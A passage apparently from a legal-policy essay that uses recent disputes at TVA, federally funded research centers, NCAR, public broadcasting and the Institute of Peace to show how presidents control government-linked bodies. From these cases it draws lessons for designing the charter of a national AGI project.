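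The pay dispute resumed a month later, on 12 March 2026, when Trump sent the directors a memorandum, the White House's *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026). He told them to give more weight to government salaries in their pay survey and to limit every employee's total pay to $500,000, "as appropriate" and if the survey supported it. They had 120 days to certify, through the president's budget office, what they had done. Camacho's *Trump asks TVA to cut CEO's salary by over 90%* (2026) notes that the memo left the decision to a board where Trump's appointees held a majority.

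Moul announced his resignation three weeks later (Camacho, *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace*, 2026). His successor, Mike Skaggs, has a salary of $500,000 and can earn up to $499,000 more in performance pay, so the board did not follow the limit exactly. Still, his pay package is the lowest of any TVA chief executive since Congress created the job in 2006 (Dassow, *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B*, 2026). The board made his appointment permanent in November (Everett, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*, 2026).

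This episode may be more worrying for an AGI project than the coal vote. Congress had let the TVA board pay market salaries, and the president got most of what he wanted without changing the law. A similar memo to an AGI corporation could drive its senior researchers to private laboratories within months. The charter could prevent this by naming the employers whose pay the board must match, so the president could not tell directors to compare researchers' pay with that of state governors.

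TVA's board may soon lose its quorum again, this time without any dismissals. WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) reports that two directors whose terms expired in May must leave by 3 January 2027, which would reduce the board to four. Trump had nominated one of them for another term and chosen a replacement for the other, but as of early November the Senate committee had not scheduled hearings. He named four more nominees on 3 December, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026). When a board needs Senate-confirmed directors for a quorum, delays in the Senate can stall a project even if the president wants it to run.

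### Two foundations and the acting chairman

The Inter-American Foundation and the African Development Foundation are much smaller government corporations that give grants to community groups abroad. The U.S. president nominates their directors and the Senate confirms them. Neither foundation's statute protects directors from dismissal, and under both, the board chooses the foundation's president.

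In February 2025 Trump ordered the Inter-American Foundation and the African Development Foundation to cut their work to the legal minimum. The White House told directors they were dismissed and named Pete Marocco, a State Department official, acting chairman of each board. At the Inter-American Foundation, the White House also dismissed the president, Sara Aviel, and Marocco appointed himself in her place. He ended nearly all the grants and began laying off the staff. At the African Development Foundation, employees refused to let him in, and he returned the next day with federal marshals.

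Aviel won a preliminary ruling in April. In *Aviel v. Gor* (2025), Judge Loren AliKhan held that Congress had given the power to dismiss the foundation's president to its board, not to the president of the United States. She also found that the U.S. president had no authority to install an acting board member, because the Constitution and the statute required the Senate's consent. An appeals court refused to suspend her order in June, and Aviel returned to work.

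In March 2025, Judge Richard Leon declined to protect Ward Brehm, the African Development Foundation's president, because Brehm had not shown that he would suffer irreparable harm. In July, in a case brought by a grant recipient and employees, Leon concluded that Marocco's appointment was probably unlawful too. These rulings were preliminary and may have changed on appeal.

A drafter can still use the reasoning about acting directors. It does not depend on protecting anyone from dismissal, so *Slaughter* does not obviously undermine it. If the reasoning holds, a president may be able to dismiss an AGI corporation's whole board quickly but needs the Senate to confirm replacements. The charter should bar acting directors and allow only a board with a quorum to appoint or dismiss the chief executive.

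Both foundations also depended on Congress for money. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress canceled $27 million for the Inter-American Foundation and $22 million for the African Development Foundation. TVA didn't depend on Congress for money, yet the change in its policy was more lasting.

### The Postal Service and Amtrak

The Postal Service is the only one of these corporations whose directors have explicit protection against removal. Up to nine governors serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president may remove them "only for cause". The governors choose and can dismiss the postmaster general. Congress adopted this arrangement in 1970 to take the mail out of party politics.

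The protection worked at least once. In the last weeks of his presidency, George H. W. Bush told the governors to drop a lawsuit against the commission that oversaw postal rates, and threatened to dismiss them if they refused. They refused, and in January 1993 a federal judge barred him from removing them while the case continued. Bush left office that month, so the appeals court never decided whether disobeying the president counts as cause for removal.

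In February 2025 Trump said he was considering merging the Postal Service with the Commerce Department, and the *Washington Post* reported that he planned to dismiss the governors. The White House denied that an order was coming. The postmaster general, Louis DeJoy, agreed in March to let Elon Musk's cost-cutting team look for savings, and resigned later that month. The governors chose his successor, David Steiner, who took office in July.

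After *Slaughter*, a president who dismisses a postal governor has a much stronger case than Bush had. The governors could argue that they run a business, but the Postal Service has its own police force and a monopoly on letters. An AGI corporation with neither would have a stronger claim to be a business.

Vacancies are also a problem here, because for-cause protection doesn't keep seats filled. The Postal Service had no Senate-confirmed governors between December 2016 and August 2018 because the Senate had confirmed no one as the old terms ran out.

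Amtrak's board appoints its chief executive, and no statute lets the US president remove him directly. Stephen Gardner nevertheless resigned as chief executive on 19 March 2025, saying he wanted Amtrak to keep the administration's confidence. News reports said the White House had asked him to go. Roger Harris, Amtrak's president, took over. There was no court case because Gardner had agreed to leave, and the effect on Amtrak's policy is harder to trace than at TVA.

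Gardner had little reason to fight because Amtrak needs federal subsidies every year and the White House could have pressed the company's directors to replace him. The head of an AGI laboratory with a large government contract would be in a similar position. The charter could require the board to publish its reasons and vote before a chief executive leaves early, which would at least make a private request harder to hide.

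### Money without independence

A corporation is financially independent when it can pay its bills without asking Congress or the president for money. It is independent in direction when its leaders can refuse the president's instructions and keep their jobs. TVA earned $14.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, almost all of it from selling electricity. In the same year it reversed its plans for coal and cut its chief executive's pay, as the president wanted.

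An AGI corporation with large sales would be financially independent, but the president could still control its direction unless its directors had valid protection from dismissal. Whether that protection is valid depends on the untested argument that running a laboratory is not an executive function. The corporation's finances would be less secure than TVA's, because AI customers can switch to a rival, whereas families need electricity every month. If the Defense Department became the largest buyer, the president would control much of the corporation's income. Building new data centers might also require federal loans.

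A government corporation that funds itself through sales could make it harder to stop a president who misuses AGI. Congress usually restrains the executive branch by refusing it money. If the president can dismiss the corporation's directors, he can keep the project running on its own revenue after Congress has turned against him. Congress could pass a law limiting the corporation's spending, but the president could veto it. An ordinary agency needs Congress to approve new money, so a majority of either house can stop him by blocking the funding.

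This complicates an older complaint that government corporations escape control. Froomkin's *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (1995) is the best-known academic statement of it, and a good deal of evidence supported it. The Congressional Research Service found that the president's budget office had once employed specialists to monitor government corporations but had lost nearly all of that capacity by the 1970s. Congressional committees gave the corporations little attention unless money or scandal was involved.

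Later events support the complaint about Congress more than the one about the president. TVA still sets its own rates and budget, and no appropriations committee could have stopped its coal decision by withholding money. But presidents had mostly chosen not to use their power over these boards. Once Trump used it, he needed only a few dismissals and a friendly Senate to change the direction of the country's largest public utility. The Postal Service is a partial exception, and its governors' protection from dismissal is now in doubt.

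An AGI charter can restore some of Congress's leverage without making the laboratory depend on yearly grants. It could let the corporation spend its income freely on salaries, safety research and existing services, but require a new act of Congress before it spends more than a stated sum on a single training run. Supporters of a race with China would consider the resulting delay unacceptable.

The charter should also specify what happens when the board loses its quorum. TVA's rule lets managers continue whatever the board has already approved, which is sensible for a power company because the electricity supply must not be interrupted. In an AGI project, the approved program might be a series of ever larger training runs. If the president dismissed five of the nine directors, those runs would continue without a board able to object. A safer rule would keep existing services and security running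 but suspend large training runs and new releases until the board regains a quorum.

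## Contracting the work to a federally funded research center

The president could dismiss TVA's directors because he appoints them. He appoints nobody at a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), where an outside operator hires the people who run the laboratory. A charter that gives an AGI project to such an operator therefore seems to avoid the problem of dismissal, but the operator still answers to its sponsor, an agency under the president.

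### The rules for research centers

Most of the rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the executive branch's rulebook for buying goods and services. An agency may set up an FFRDC to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. The center gets unusual access to government data and facilities. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency.

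The agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement for up to five years, and they can renew it for up to five years at a time. The agreement states the center's mission and how they will divide the assets if it ends. Before each renewal, the agency must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and independent. The agency's head then decides whether to renew. If the agency no longer wants the center, another agency can take over as sponsor, but its head will normally answer to the president too.

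The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* (2016) requires a sponsor to make sure that existing alternatives cannot meet the need, and to publish notices, before it formally changes a center's basic mission. This could slow a president who wanted to turn an AGI safety laboratory into a weapons laboratory, but not one who only wanted the laboratory to train larger models.

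Two of the rules fit an independent AGI project badly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* describes a center's tasks as "integral to the mission and operation of the sponsoring agency". Government lawyers could quote that phrase against anyone who claimed that the laboratory's work was not executive. Under the same regulation, the government does not intend centers to use their privileged access to compete with private companies. An AGI center could have trouble selling its models in competition with OpenAI or Google, and without sales it would depend on its sponsor for money.

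The executive branch is also rewriting the FAR. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, by the law firm Schwabe, explains that interim texts have replaced every part of it while formal rulemaking continues. The interim text, *FAR Part 35* (2025), still has sections on sponsoring agreements, reviews and termination, now numbered 35.401 to 35.409. The proposals of 23 June 2026 described in *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, do not cover Part 35. The White House budget office says two more packages will follow (OMB 2026). If Congress wants a review or notice requirement to bind the president, it should put it in the charter, where he cannot change it by regulation.

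### Who owns and approves what

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under management and operating contracts, which cover sites that the government owns or controls. The practice goes back to 1943, when the University of California agreed to operate Los Alamos for the Army. Individual contracts differ, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

| | During the contract | If the operator changes |
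|---|---|---|
| Staff | The operator employs them and the department covers the cost | Most move to the new operator |
| Buildings and computers | The government usually owns them | They stay with the government |
| Inventions and data | A university or nonprofit can often own its inventions, but the government may use them and the data | The government keeps its rights |
| Work plan | The department approves and funds it | The department can revise it for the new operator |
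| Laboratory director | The operator chooses, with the department's approval | The new operator chooses, again with approval |

An AGI project's most valuable result would be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. The standard contract clauses were not written with weights in mind, but the weights would probably count as data or software produced under the contract, which the government can normally use as it likes and share with others. The sponsor could then give a copy to the Defense Department even if the operator objected. A charter meant to prevent this has to specify who owns the weights and who may copy them.

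### Why the removal cases barely apply

Laboratory employees are generally not officers of the United States, because they work for a contractor and have no authority to carry out federal law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution prescribes no method for appointing people who are not officers. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court held that contractors working at Sandia and Los Alamos, two nuclear weapons laboratories, were separate enough from the government to owe state taxes, even though the government paid their costs and owned the property they bought for the work.

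*Slaughter* therefore does not let the president dismiss a laboratory director, so Congress does not need a for-cause clause to protect the director. The operator can offer the director a long employment contract, as any university could. This reasoning holds only while the laboratory makes no binding decisions about outsiders, and the private nondelegation doctrine would forbid such decisions anyway.

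The president can remove the officials who head the sponsoring agencies. The energy secretary serves at will. The director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which sponsors several research centers, has a six-year term, but the president can end it early under the statute. Either official can change the work a center does or cut its budget. The usual terms of a federal contract also let the government end the contract "for convenience", without accusing the operator of anything. The operator then recovers its costs but not the profit it expected to make.

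### Following an order to the laboratory

Suppose the Energy Department sponsors an AGI laboratory that a university operates. The president wants a large training run to start next week, but the laboratory's safety case is unfinished. He has no direct authority over the laboratory director, so he calls the energy secretary.

The secretary may refuse an illegal order. If the charter requires a finished safety case, he has a good legal reason to refuse. Without that requirement, he can only say that the order is unwise. Either way, the president can dismiss him and usually name an acting secretary at once.

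The secretary then needs a contracting officer, the civil servant with written authority to sign, change and end contracts. A contracting officer must check that a contract action is lawful, and federal law forbids punishing employees for refusing to break the law. But the department can withdraw the officer's authority or give the contract to another officer. An officer who objects only because she thinks the training run is dangerous has no clear right to refuse.

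The university gets the instruction next, and its rights depend on the contract. It can refuse work that is outside the contract's scope or would break the law. If it only thinks the instruction is wrong, the standard disputes clause requires it to keep working while it pursues its claim. Energy Department contracts also let the contracting officer add departmental directives after hearing the operator's comments. The department grades its operators every year, so a university that resists may lose part of its fee, its chance of an extension, and eventually the contract.

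Last, the laboratory director can decline to start the run, and the law gives contractor employees some protection if they report illegal or dangerous conduct. But the university can dismiss him or ask his deputy to start the run. If the project is classified, the government can act more directly by suspending his security clearance. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions, and without a clearance he cannot enter much of the laboratory.

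The university is the hardest of these to replace, because a new operator has to take over thousands of employees and a complicated site, whereas a president can find a new secretary or contracting officer within days. How much this protects the project depends on whether the university is willing to refuse and whether the charter gives it legal grounds to.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order compares the program's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, and allows him to put a political appointee in charge of daily operations.

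The secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on one of them. On 18 December 2025, the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to support the work.

The order is addressed to the secretary and applies to the contractors through their contracts. The contractors had little basis for refusing, because computing and AI research were already part of the laboratories' missions and the department approves their work plans. Trump could therefore set a common AI program for the laboratories without a new act of Congress, as long as he stayed within existing law and funding.

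A president could start a national AGI project the same way, by directing the secretary to add AGI to the laboratories' work. The laboratories would need far more money for computing than they have now, and Congress could impose conditions when asked for it. But a project that began with private companies' chips and models might not have to ask Congress until it was well advanced.

### The National Center for Atmospheric Research

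The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, is an FFRDC that studies weather and climate. NSF established it in 1960, and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has always run it. In 2026 NSF and UCAR went to court over NCAR's supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the documents in the case show how a White House decision reaches a laboratory.

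According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, the White House budget office began considering a breakup of NCAR in November 2025. The office's director, Russell Vought, announced the breakup on social media on 16 December, before anyone had told NCAR or UCAR. CBS News' *Judge blocks dismantling of Colorado's National Center for Atmospheric Research* reports that his announcement called NCAR "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country".

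NSF then asked the public for ideas about NCAR's future, with a deadline of 13 March 2026, but it acted before the deadline. On 4 February, NSF's acting chief of staff told the head of its research facilities to pursue a transfer of the supercomputing center to the University of Wyoming. Eight days later, an agreements officer with the power to end UCAR's agreement wrote to NCAR's director that NSF had decided on the transfer. She gave no reason beyond a "review and restructuring effort" and barred UCAR and NCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without NSF's approval. An NSF program director gave "Because NSF has said so" as the explanation for the decision when he met UCAR's leaders in March.

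The letter came less than two months after Vought's post, and the court's order mentions no official who refused to pass the instruction on.

UCAR's ownership of the supercomputing center gave it little security. An agreement with its Wyoming partners gave UCAR "sole responsibility and authority" to run the center, but its agreements with NSF allowed the agency to direct a transfer of ownership. Under the same clause, an AGI operator's sponsor could direct it to transfer its data center to someone else.

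Pampuro reports in *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab* that UCAR sued on 16 March. On 1 June, Judge R. Brooke Jackson barred NSF, while the case continues, from taking away any of UCAR's or NCAR's rights, resources or responsibilities connected with the supercomputing center. He found that NSF's decision was probably unlawful because the agency had given no reasons and had ignored its own request for comments, which drew about 2,500 responses.

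Jackson wrote that the evidence suggested retaliation against Colorado had played at least some role, but his two main grounds did not depend on it. CBS News describes his view more strongly, reporting that he agreed with UCAR that the administration was taking political revenge on the state because its governor had refused to release a former county clerk convicted over the 2020 election. The injunction covers only the supercomputing center, not the plans for the rest of NCAR.

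UCAR (2026) argued that NSF had no authority to order the transfer. Jackson did not decide that question, and he acknowledged that NSF might have reached the same result by a proper process. The agency could therefore read the comments, write down its reasons and order the transfer again. UCAR would then have a harder case to win, although evidence of retaliation could still count against NSF.

Meanwhile, eight employees left the group that works with the supercomputers between December and April, and at least half cited uncertainty about UCAR's future. Another 25 left other parts of UCAR, some for similar reasons. UCAR estimated that recruiting and training replacements would take between six months and three years. According to the headline of *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026), the damage may already be done. Researchers at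 an AGI laboratory could have offers from private companies within days, so threatening its contract might do as much harm as ending it.

On 20 August 2026, an environmental group filed a second lawsuit, this one against the closure of NCAR as a whole (Kusnetz, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*; SEJ, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*).

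An Energy Department contractor might not be able to repeat UCAR's success in court. UCAR runs NCAR under a cooperative agreement, a form of financial assistance, and it sued in an ordinary federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act. National laboratory operators have procurement contracts, and disputes over those usually go to a special court or an appeals board, which can award money but will rarely put an operator back in charge.

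### Los Alamos changes hands

A sponsor can replace a research center's operator through open competition, as the Energy Department did at Los Alamos. After a series of management and security failures, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced in April 2003 that the University of California would have to compete for the contract to run the laboratory, which it had held for sixty years. In December 2005 the department chose a company that the university had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other partners, and that company took over in June 2006.

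In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and the government later decided to hold another competition for the contract to run the laboratory. Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M and the nonprofit Battelle, won it in June 2018 and took over that November. Its contract can run until 2028 if the government uses every option to extend it.

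The first change of operator took more than three years from announcement to handover. A delay that long would hinder a president who wants a more obedient operator, and in AI it could cover several generations of models. But the weapons work continued under all three operators, mostly with the same staff in the same buildings. The sponsor also has influence long before a handover, because an operator expecting a competition has good reason to please the agency that will judge it.

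### Whether an operator would walk out

Defenders of contractor-run laboratories can argue that a respected operator restrains its sponsor. Scientists may prefer to work for a university, and a president who forced a famous university to resign from an AGI project would have to explain why. An operator also has its own lawyers and allies. UCAR sued its sponsor and won the first round, and CBS News reports that more than 80 lawmakers from both parties opposed the breakup of NCAR.

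Withdrawal has a poor record of stopping the work, however. AT&T had run the Sandia weapons laboratory since 1949, at President Truman's request. In 1992 it announced that it would not renew the contract, and in October 1993 the defense company Martin Marietta took over. AT&T left for business reasons, but if an operator left in protest, the government would still keep the computers and probably the weights, and could look for a replacement with fewer objections. If only the most scrupulous universities resign, their departure makes the project easier to misuse.

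The operator's right to leave may also be limited. Standard federal contracts let the government, but not the contractor, terminate for convenience, so an operator that has not negotiated that right may have to wait for the contract to expire.

Universities also have other federal money to lose. In the summer of 2025 the administration suspended about $584 million in research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, over its handling of antisemitism and other complaints. A federal judge ordered much of the money restored. The University of California system also helps run Los Alamos, and its leaders would have to consider the risk to every campus before they defied the president over one laboratory. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, UCAR's complaint alleges similar pressure, including the end of a separate agreement with another federal agency and unusual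 reporting demands.

Reputation works only if the public learns about the dispute, and NSF's letter shows how easily a sponsor can try to prevent that. Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech* (2026) reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests. An operator that wanted to warn a congressional committee about an AGI project might have to tell the president's staff first, and if the project were classified, it could tell almost nobody else.

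I therefore expect a good operator to delay an improper order and perhaps expose it, but not to stop a president who persists. This check is strongest when the laboratory is public and its operator has plenty of other income, and weakest when the laboratory is secret.

### Terms that would strengthen the operator

Congress could make it less risky for the operator to refuse the sponsor by writing the main terms of the contract into the charter. The sponsor could then end the contract or change the operator only for listed reasons, such as fraud or serious security failures, and only after publishing its evidence. Refusing to train a model that lacks a finished safety case would not count as a reason. The operator could challenge the decision in an ordinary federal court and would stay in place until the court ruled.

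These limits have a stronger legal basis than for-cause protection for a government board. Congress has always set rules for how agencies buy things, and *Slaughter* concerns the dismissal of officers. The government could reply that a department must be able to direct contractors who do its own work. A defense mission would strengthen that reply, as it would for a government-run laboratory.

The charter should also ensure that the operator's resignation delays the project. It could suspend large training runs whenever the operator leaves, until a new operator has written its own safety case and outside experts have reviewed it. A president who drove out a university operator would then lose months of progress. He might accept that delay near the end of a project, when the existing model already did what he wanted, so the same clause would have to stop the sponsor from copying or using the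 weights during the suspension.

Funding would remain the sponsor's easiest means of pressure. A department barred from ending a contract can still ask Congress for a smaller budget or release funds late. Congress could appropriate several years of funding at once and set the dates on which the department must pay it out. This would give the operator time to sue before it ran out of money, and UCAR's staff losses suggest it would need that time.

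## Chartering a nonprofit

Unlike the operator of a federally funded research center, a chartered nonprofit has no sponsor that can end its contract. Congress can fund it directly and give it its own board. The bodies that Roberts listed in *Slaughter* as lacking executive power, such as Georgetown University, are also nonprofits, but presidents do not choose their boards.

In 2025 the Trump administration moved against three nonprofits that depended on federal money: the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the United States Institute of Peace, and Natcast, which ran a semiconductor research program. The broadcasting corporation and Natcast have since closed, and the institute lost nearly all its staff. Each had a different legal weakness, and an AGI charter could avoid several of them.

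### A ban on federal control

Congress authorized the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. The president nominated its nine directors, no more than five from one party, and the Senate confirmed them for six-year terms. *Corporation for Public Broadcasting sues Trump in fight for control* (Folkenflik, 2025) reports that the law kept federal officials off the board. Congress also approved the corporation's money two years ahead. In 1975, a House committee expected this to reduce the risk of political interference.

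The law's most useful clause for a drafter concerns federal control. Under 47 U.S.C. § 398, nothing in the act authorizes any federal department, agency, officer or employee to exercise "any direction, supervision, or control" over the corporation, its grantees or its bylaws, with an exception for rules on equal employment. The clause only denies officials authority under that act, so a president could still look for authority in another law. An AGI charter should prohibit such control outright and let the project sue anyone who violates the prohibition.

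But the act did not mention dismissal by the president. Its only rule on losing a board seat applied to directors who attended fewer than half of a year's meetings.

On 28 April 2025, the White House personnel office sent a two-sentence email to three directors, Laura Ross, Thomas Rothman and Diane Kaplan, ending their positions immediately. The board then had only five members because four seats were vacant. The three directors and the corporation sued the next day.

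On 8 June, Judge Randolph Moss refused to block the dismissals. The Department of Justice's later complaint, *United States v. Ross* (2025), quotes the central part of his reasoning. Congress had placed the corporation under the District of Columbia's nonprofit law wherever that law is consistent with the act. That law allows whoever appoints a director to dismiss that director with or without cause, unless the corporation's articles or bylaws provide otherwise. In April 2025 the articles and bylaws contained no such exception, so Moss concluded that the president probably had the power to remove the three directors "at the time he acted".

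According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*, the judge also saw no urgent harm because replacements would need Senate confirmation, which he thought would probably take longer than the lawsuit. He let the directors ask again if officials took steps to interfere with the corporation's independence.

In the part of his opinion that favored the corporation, Moss found that Congress had meant to prevent the president and his subordinates "from directing, supervising, or controlling the Corporation". The Corporation for Public Broadcasting's *Court Recognizes CPB's Independence; Board Members Remain* (2025) quoted that finding the same day but did not mention that he had denied the injunction.

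The two halves are compatible if choosing directors is separate from directing their decisions. On Moss's reading, the president could probably dismiss directors he had appointed but could not tell the board which stations to fund. If an AGI project had the same charter, he could not order a training run, but he could dismiss the directors who voted against it. The ban on control would still have some value, because staff could lawfully ignore a White House order while the seats were empty.

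The government had an argument for removing directors whatever the corporation's legal status. If the corporation was part of the government, as the *Lebron* test suggests, the power to appoint directors implied a power to remove them. If it was private, the District's nonprofit law led to the same result. A sentence in the charter restricting dismissal would have answered both arguments, at least until a court decided whether the Constitution allowed the restriction.

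### Protecting directors through a bylaw

On 15 May 2025, seventeen days after the email, the board tried to supply the missing sentence itself by amending the bylaws to say that nobody, "including the President of the United States", could remove a director without a two-thirds vote of the other directors. Four directors voted for the change and one was absent.

A bylaw is attractive because a board can adopt it quickly and without asking Congress. D.C. law expressly lets bylaws change the default rule on dismissal, and the ban on federal control specifically covered the bylaws of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Sullivan (2025) reports in *DC Judge Won't Intervene In CPB Board Firings* that Judge Moss noted that the change would protect directors in the future. The corporation went further and announced that the bylaw kept the three directors in office.

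That claim was weak because the bylaw did not exist when Trump dismissed them. On 15 July the Justice Department sued the three in a quo warranto action, an old procedure for removing people who hold an office unlawfully. The department asked the court to void everything they had done as directors since April and make them repay any compensation.

The department made two further objections that could defeat even a bylaw adopted in time. It noted that at least two of the dismissed directors had voted for the bylaw, so people who no longer held office had helped pass a rule to protect themselves. It also argued that the District's law applies only where it is consistent with the federal act, and that because the act lets the president appoint directors and does not limit their removal, a bylaw cannot add a limit.

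The objection about timing is right, and the one about the vote depends on whether the April dismissals were valid. Whether the bylaws conflict with the federal act is harder to decide. Congress put the corporation under a nonprofit law that allows such bylaws, and said officials could not control them. But the Supreme Court requires very clear language to find that Congress took away an appointing officer's power to dismiss, and a general reference to local nonprofit law is not very clear. No court appears to have settled the point.

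An AGI charter could remove this doubt by expressly authorizing the bylaw or, better, by including the rule itself. Once the president had filled enough seats, the board could quickly repeal a bylaw, but changing the charter would take another act of Congress.

The two-thirds rule also works less well than it first appears. On a full board of nine, removing a director would take six of the other eight votes. Four directors who stick together can block the removal of any one of them, because only five other votes remain. A group of three is too small, because the other six directors can vote them out one at a time. A president who has filled six seats could therefore use those directors to remove the other three within the rule.

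The same rule would protect directors who deserve to be dismissed. If four members of an AGI board were building secret loyalties into its systems, they could keep each other in office. The charter should provide another way to remove a director for proven misconduct, such as a court order after a hearing.

If directors are officers who exercise executive power, *Slaughter* would override a two-thirds rule in a statute or a bylaw. The broadcasting corporation decided who received federal grants, which *Buckley* suggests may be work reserved for officers. An AGI nonprofit that spent its money on its own laboratory would have a stronger defense.

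### Requiring the board's consent to dismiss the chief executive

A November 2026 ruling on Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, gives drafters a more secure way to protect the person below the board. Under a 2021 law, nobody can remove Voice of America's director without the approval of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board. Trump had dismissed six of that board's seven members. In the summer of 2025, officials tried to reassign the director, Michael Abramowitz, to a post in North Carolina, and when he declined, they removed him without the board's approval.

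RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for Abramowitz on 10 November. The court reasoned that Congress may regulate how certain lower-ranking officers are removed, and that the president still has ultimate control because he can dismiss the board members who must approve a removal. It concluded that the arrangement was valid even after *Slaughter*.

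The ruling supports a rule that only the board can dismiss an AGI nonprofit's chief executive, the same rule Sara Aviel relied on at the Inter-American Foundation. It makes this protection look safer than a for-cause clause for the same person, because a board can approve a dismissal for any reason. However, Presidents Obama and Biden appointed the three judges, and another panel or the Supreme Court could disagree.

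The director of Voice of America kept his job, but the administration had put about 1,300 other employees on indefinite leave and cut back the broadcasts, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*. An AGI chief executive with a secure post and no staff could still refuse to sign an order, but could not do any safety research.

### How public broadcasting lost its money

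The three directors Trump had dismissed kept attending meetings and voting through at least June. Patricia Harrison, the corporation's chief executive and a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee, treated them as lawful directors. The other two directors were not federal officials. The administration therefore had no one inside the corporation who could hand over its accounts, and it needed a court to remove the three.

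In July 2025, before a court decided that case, Congress canceled the corporation's funding for the two years to September 2027, about $1.1 billion that it had already promised. The cancellation needed only a simple majority in each house. Funding the corporation two years in advance had protected it from a yearly budget fight, but not from a president whose party controlled Congress.

Ross and Rothman dropped out of the directors' lawsuit in July and August, and Kaplan later resigned from the board. The corporation began to dissolve, and Moss dismissed the lawsuit as moot on 14 January 2026 at both sides' request.

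The result also weakened a court victory for the stations. In May 2025, Trump had ordered the corporation and federal agencies to stop funding the broadcasters NPR and PBS, which he called biased. *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (Tan, Puhala and Opheim, 2025) reports that Moss later held the order unconstitutional because it punished the broadcasters for their views. He barred the agencies from enforcing it but could not do the same for the corporation, which no longer existed.

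An AGI project's money would be safer if the government paid several years of it into the nonprofit's own accounts early, because Congress can cancel unspent money that is still in the Treasury.

### The takeover of the Institute of Peace

Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit to study how to prevent wars and to train people to resolve conflicts. The president appointed twelve of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. The other three seats belonged to the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the president of the National Defense University. Unlike the broadcasting act, the institute's charter allowed the president to remove the appointed directors only on the grounds and by the procedures in the statute.

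The administration used those three seats to take control of the institute. On 14 March 2025, Trump dismissed the appointed directors without using the statutory grounds for removal. The three officials, now the only board members, replaced the institute's president. On 17 March, personnel from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency took over the headquarters with the help of officers from three law enforcement agencies.

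The new management gave the headquarters to the General Services Administration, the government's property agency, and dismissed nearly all the employees. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* (2025) valued the building at $500 million and reported that the institute's financial assets went to the same agency.

Private donors had given $70 million towards the headquarters, and the institute's endowment held $15 million in donations and $10 million in unspent federal money. Those assets helped only while the original board controlled them. The statute also let the institute spend private gifts only on its buildings and on hospitality, so donors could not have replaced Congress in paying salaries.

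Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the institute on 19 May in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, published on FindLaw. She held that the institute was part of the government but outside the executive branch. She reasoned that it was an independent research and training body that served Congress as well as the president and had little or no executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its directors. She declared the takeover's results void and ordered the dismissed directors back into office.

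Her order in the institute's favor stood for less than six weeks. On 27 June, in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three judges appointed by Trump suspended it during the appeal. They agreed that the institute was governmental, but found that it probably exercised substantial executive power in two ways.

One was mediation. The institute had brought Palestinians and Israelis together to discuss recovery in Gaza, and had talked informally with the embassies of Armenia and Azerbaijan about ending their war. The Philippine government had asked it to help discreetly with a ceasefire. The judges agreed with the U.S. government that brokering peace between warring parties abroad is plainly an executive function.

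The other was what the judges called soft power, meaning influence through attraction rather than force. The institute gave grants and fellowships to foreign leaders and scholars and offered training to noncitizens. Because Congress had meant these programs to advance the nation's interest in peace, the judges refused to treat them as merely informative. They also noted that the institute could use the words "United States" in its name.

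This reasoning has a gap, because private groups such as the Carter Center also mediate in foreign conflicts, and universities award fellowships to foreigners, without exercising executive power. The judges' better point is that, unlike a private charity, a governmental body with an official name and a federal budget can commit the country in the eyes of foreign governments. That supports presidential control over mediation more than over scholarships.

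The full court declined to reconsider the stay in July 2025. In September it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. The institute's lawyers asked to lift part of the stay because its assets were at risk in the meantime, but they lost again in November.
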